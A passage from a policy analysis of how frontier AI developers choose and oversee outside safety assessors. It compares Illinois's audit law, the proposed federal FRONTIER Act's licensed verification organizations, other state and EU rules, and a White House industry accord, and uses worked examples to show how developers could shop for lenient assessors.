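| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Not stated, presumably the developer | Developer |
| Conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | IVO must show independence from the AI industry | Assessor must be "independent", which is undefined |
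| Fees that depend on the result | Banned | No ban in the bill | No ban reported |
| Who sees the report first | Developer | Developer and government at the same time | Not stated, but a board committee receives it |
| Publication | Redacted, within 30 days | Redacted, within 30 days | No duty reported |
| Dismissing the assessor | No rule | No rule | No rule reported |
| Rotation | No rule | No rule | No rule reported |
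| Oversight of assessors | None | Licence, which the government can revoke | None reported |
| Assessor's liability | No special rule for audits | Immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes | No special rule reported |

### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026. The version that the state Senate passed covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 2028 these companies must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they obeyed the law's rules on frameworks and public reports.

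The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, but the developer decides what that framework requires. Suppose a framework requires a team to spend two days testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the team spent two days, the auditor has to report that the developer followed its framework, even if the auditor thinks the job needed two months. A developer with an undemanding framework can get a good report from a strict auditor, so it has less reason to look for a lenient one.

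The Illinois law is strictest about money. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not let any payment depend on the audit's results. As in company auditing, an auditor still has an incentive to please the client in order to be rehired the next year. The law's definitions also don't include "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not, and the law doesn't list any services that auditors are barred from selling to their clients. Anthropic's own test of independence, which excludes evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally, is stricter on paper.

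The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. This prevents the simplest kind of selective disclosure, in which a company keeps a finished audit to itself. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts. But state officials also receive the redacted copy, and the law gives them no clear right to see the rest, so they may be unable to check whether a cut was necessary.

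The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. There are good security reasons for this, but it could leave too few working papers for anyone to check the audit later. The PCAOB's inspections of company auditors depend on such papers.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of assessor

Three sponsors from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, and it was still there in early September. On September 17, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of September, President Trump still opposed federal legislation,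 and the Speaker called consensus on it "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

If the bill did pass, it would probably end the Illinois audits before or soon after they began. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. States could then no longer use their own rules in these areas to make up for weaknesses in the federal ones.

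One part of the bill copies the Illinois audit rules almost word for word, including the ban on fees that depend on results. It would apply to developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need an audit under the bill, but not in Illinois. The government would also receive an unredacted copy of the published report.

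The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. In the biological-weapons example, the IVO could object that two days of testing was too little.

The IVO's reports would follow a fixed sequence:

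1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems.
3. The IVO has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion of its plans.

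The best protection against selective disclosure in the U.S. House of Representatives bill is that the IVO's report goes to the developer and officials at the same time. The developer can still improve its work, but officials already have the original criticism. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, readers could see how weak the first argument had been only because METR chose to publish both of its reviews. However, the bill does not stop an IVO from showing its client a draft first. The developer could then negotiate changes, and officials would receive only the milder version.

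An IVO would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its report would have to describe any important limit on that access. If this rule applied to Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, OpenAI could no longer simply decide which evidence the assessor could see. It could impose security measures only if they were narrowly designed to protect its secrets.

The rules on redaction are also better than those in Illinois. If federal or state lawyers think a developer has cut too much from the public version, they can ask the Commerce Department to compare it with the original. But the developer may remove whatever is "reasonably necessary" to protect its risk-prevention mechanisms. A safety report is mostly about those mechanisms, so the public could still get a conclusion with little of the evidence for it.

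### Would an IVO have reason to be strict?

Each IVO applicant would propose its own tests and methods. The Commerce Department would have to find every part of the applicant's plan adequate, and would also set minimum requirements for all assessments. IVOs could still differ above that minimum, and a developer could learn how by asking each one about its methods.

Suppose that four applicants for an audit licence would pass 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of inadequate systems. A developer that knows its system is inadequate would prefer the last. If officials refuse that applicant a licence, the developer's best chance of passing falls from 40% to 20%. Licensing can therefore reduce the gain from opinion shopping without ending it, provided that officials can tell from the applicants' written plans which ones are more lenient.

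An IVO that turned out to be too lenient could lose its licence. The bill requires the Commerce Department to revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified fail to reach an acceptable level of risk reduction. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Whether this threat would work depends on how often officials would discover a missed failure. For example, a hypothetical IVO might have three clients, each worth $10 million in future profit, and find a possible weakness at one of them. If reporting the weakness raised the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points, it would cost the IVO $2 million on average. Keeping quiet would put the IVO's licence at risk, and with it the whole $30 million, so silence would cost less on average if the chance of losing the licence over it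 were below about 7%.

If only a disaster could reveal the weakness, the chance would probably be much lower than that. But the bill lets officials order a new assessment at any time to confirm earlier findings. If they repeated one assessment in ten, and the new assessor found the weakness 80% of the time, the IVO would face an 8% chance of losing its licence and would do better to report the problem. An IVO with only one client would have less to lose, so officials would have to repeat a quarter of its assessments to have the same effect.

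These repeat assessments resemble the checks by engineering colleges in Gujarat, but the bill sets no minimum number. It also leaves unclear who would choose the second assessor. Officials could order "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, which seems to let them choose, or they could tell the developer to obtain an assessment, which might let the developer choose.

The licence rule could also encourage false alarms. An IVO loses its licence for missing a real problem, but the bill does not list raising an imaginary one as grounds for revocation. A cautious IVO might protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, with a remedy for each. Officials would then struggle to pick out the serious ones.

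### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill would remove the other main threat to a careless assessor, which is being sued. If a model caused a catastrophe, people who suffered losses generally could not sue the IVO that had assessed it, as long as the IVO was licensed at the time of the assessment. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. Victims would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and would lose if the IVO had met its legal obligations and followed the government's guidance.

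If an IVO carelessly overlooked an obvious danger and people died, their families could therefore not sue it. A company that lost $1 billion could not sue even if the IVO had lied. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly make false statements, but its fines of up to $1 million a day apply to developers. The main penalty for an IVO is losing its licence.

A serious argument for immunity is that no small evaluator could pay the damages from the events the bill is concerned with, which kill or badly injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Without immunity, METR and similar groups might never apply for a licence, leaving the work to a few large firms or to companies with too little money to be worth suing.

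But the immunity also covers large firms that could pay damages. This immunity and the lack of a ban on contingent fees make the bill's rules for IVOs weaker than the ordinary rules for company auditors. The Commerce Department could not restore liability that Congress had removed, but it could ban contingent fees, because it would have to issue regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest and report their sources of income.

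The requirement that an IVO be independent of the AI industry might be strict. For example, a regulator could reasonably decide that Accenture is disqualified because it helps businesses adopt AI. Small specialists could still take part as subcontractors, but they would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO that hired them.

### Changing assessors without an announcement

Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act bill has a rule about dismissing an assessor. An American public company must announce a change of auditor, but an AI developer would not have to announce that it had dismissed its assessor.

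A developer in Illinois could hire an auditor in February, be warned in June that the auditor has found serious departures from the framework, and end the contract before there is a report. It could then hire another auditor in July and publish a favourable report in December. The developer would have published every audit report it received. The law requires the second auditor to list its staff and describe its methods, but does not require anyone to disclose that there was a first auditor.

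An IVO would be harder to silence. It decides how often to report, subject to the six-month minimum, so an IVO that expected to lose its client could send its findings to the government at once. It could also refer violations to the Attorney General, and would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer must give the government the IVO's name and contact details after each report, so officials would notice a change of IVO and could ask the former one why.

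That would still depend on an official taking an interest. The bill does not give the former IVO a right to comment on its dismissal, nor does it require the new IVO to speak to the former one. A developer could also ask five IVOs how they would judge a difficult case before hiring any of them, without disclosing the answers to anyone. Sections 3 to 5, which contain the audit and licensing rules, do not mention such consultations.

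The rules also do not require rotation, though that may be sensible while there are so few qualified assessors. The Commerce Department can make other rules "reasonably necessary" for overseeing IVOs, so it could probably require developers to report dismissals, but it is unclear whether it would. The audit section of Illinois's law gives officials no similar power.

### Weaker duties in other places

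California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved before a release. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar transparency duties and also does not require an audit. Disclosures under both laws can show whether a developer used outside evaluators, but they reveal much less about why it chose those particular evaluators.

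Connecticut's independent verification organization (IVO) pilot is voluntary, unlike the Illinois requirement, and offers companies a benefit in lawsuits. A company seeking that benefit can compare up to five definitions of acceptable risk before it chooses an assessor.

Only the European Union requires a developer to explain its choice of evaluator. The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. In their report to the EU's AI Office, they must justify their choice by the evaluator's qualifications and include any available report from the evaluator, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

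A developer that had avoided a strict evaluator could still give a respectable reason, but it would have to do so in writing, and a regulator could compare that reason with what the developer wrote about its previous model. If the developer praised an evaluator's expertise one year and dropped that evaluator the next, the regulator would have a reason to ask questions.

The code requires a developer to use an outside evaluator unless its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe, or an early search found nobody suitable. The code suggests a public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days. A developer that preferred not to be tested could offer terms that few evaluators would accept, and then report that its search had failed. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign when it came out.

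### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page agreement signed on September 29 by the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the agreement, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

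President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that no way to enforce it was announced. The companies did agree on December 3 to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31. The independent committees should aim to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

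The order of these dates gives managers a lot of influence. A company can hire its auditor a month before it must settle the standards the auditor will apply, and before its committee has met to review the accord. The accord's committees receive the auditor's report, but nothing reported so far shows that they can choose the auditor, the way audit committees at American public companies can.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. Their task has also changed. In September the outside assessor was supposed to judge whether a company's controls worked, but the White House's December statement calls for an auditor "to monitor model safety". Judging controls takes someone who can examine an organisation's procedures, while monitoring model safety seems to need someone who can test models, and a company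 could choose whichever version of the task suited it.

OpenAI already counts its embedded assessments, such as Transluce's six-week study, towards the accord. A much longer audit of all the company's safeguards would presumably count too, so readers learn little about an audit from hearing that a company has kept its promise to hire an auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the same complaint. The accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that a company might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or that customers might mistake a narrow report for approval of a whole system. Desai's proposed solution includes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and outside checks on the quality of their work.

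Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and could gain from such rules. Small research groups might find accreditation expensive, even if they are better at testing models. The criticism is still right, as anyone can confirm by reading the published commitments. But accreditation would only partly address it. SOC 2 reports also come from a regulated profession, and if the allegations about Delve are true, hundreds of clients got theirs without a real examination.

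The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They have the expertise to do this well, but they would be writing the rules that their own auditors use to judge them.

### Telling a thorough audit from a shallow one

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that would show readers how much an audit can prove. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited examination of particular systems. Higher levels require more access and broader checks of the company, and at AAL-4 auditors would verify the company's claims continuously and could detect attempts to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels need methods that do not yet exist.

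A company might hire one firm for six weeks while its rival gives another firm nearly full access for a year. Both can announce a favourable "independent audit". If each report had to state its level, the first company could still buy the cheaper examination, but its customers would see which level it had chosen. The levels would do less to stop a company from choosing the more lenient of two assessors at the same level.

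Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act bill requires such a label. Both require assessors to describe their methods, and the bill also requires IVOs to describe the limits on their access. An expert could work out roughly how thorough an assessment was from those descriptions, but a hospital manager choosing between two AI products probably could not.

The levels also do not specify who is independent enough to do the work. Letting several organisations assess a system at once, as the AI Evaluator Forum wants, would reveal some of the differences in judgement that a client can exploit. However, neither Illinois nor the bill requires more than one assessor per job.

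### Should assessors compete for developers' business?

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs come from an older idea about private regulation that Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, governments would decide what results they want and license competing private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy the services of one regulator. Fathom's model legislation on IVOs builds on this approach. In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which developers that accepted a licensed private overseer would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

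Supporters think competition would produce better methods. If one verifier finds a better way of catching deception, for example, its competitors will have to improve or lose business. A test written into a regulation can be out of date within months, whereas a private verifier can change its tests whenever the models change, and can pay its experts more than a government would. Having several verifiers also makes it less likely that one blind spot will affect every developer.

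Critics object to that last step because the developer is the customer. A verifier can win its business by being faster, cheaper or more skilful, but also by being more lenient. The AI Frontiers essay against SB 813 objects to letting developers hire their own verifiers for this reason. New York's emissions-testing garages passed more cars where they had more competitors, even though they were licensed and their fees were capped.

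Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that has called for stronger AI rules. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows that even people who want independent assessment have doubts about the bill.

Supporters of licensed competition can answer that passing dirty cars keeps a garage's customers only if the state fails to notice. Under Hadfield's proposal, the government would watch the results and shut down any private regulator whose clients did badly. A developer whose IVO was shut down would have to find another and start again, so it would have some reason to avoid the most lenient one.

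This works well where bad results are common. Officials can retest a few hundred cars and soon discover which garages cheat. Catastrophes from AI would hopefully be rare. Suppose two IVOs have six clients each, and the careful one keeps each client's risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year while the careless one lets it rise to 2%. The careless IVO would still have a 30% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 55% for the careful one. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that an IVO was careful.

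Officials would therefore have to judge IVOs by something more frequent than disasters, such as repeat assessments or smaller incidents. The FRONTIER Act bill would give them power to collect much of this information. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. The reports would not have to cover how often each IVO approves its clients, or what happened after a developer switched IVOs.
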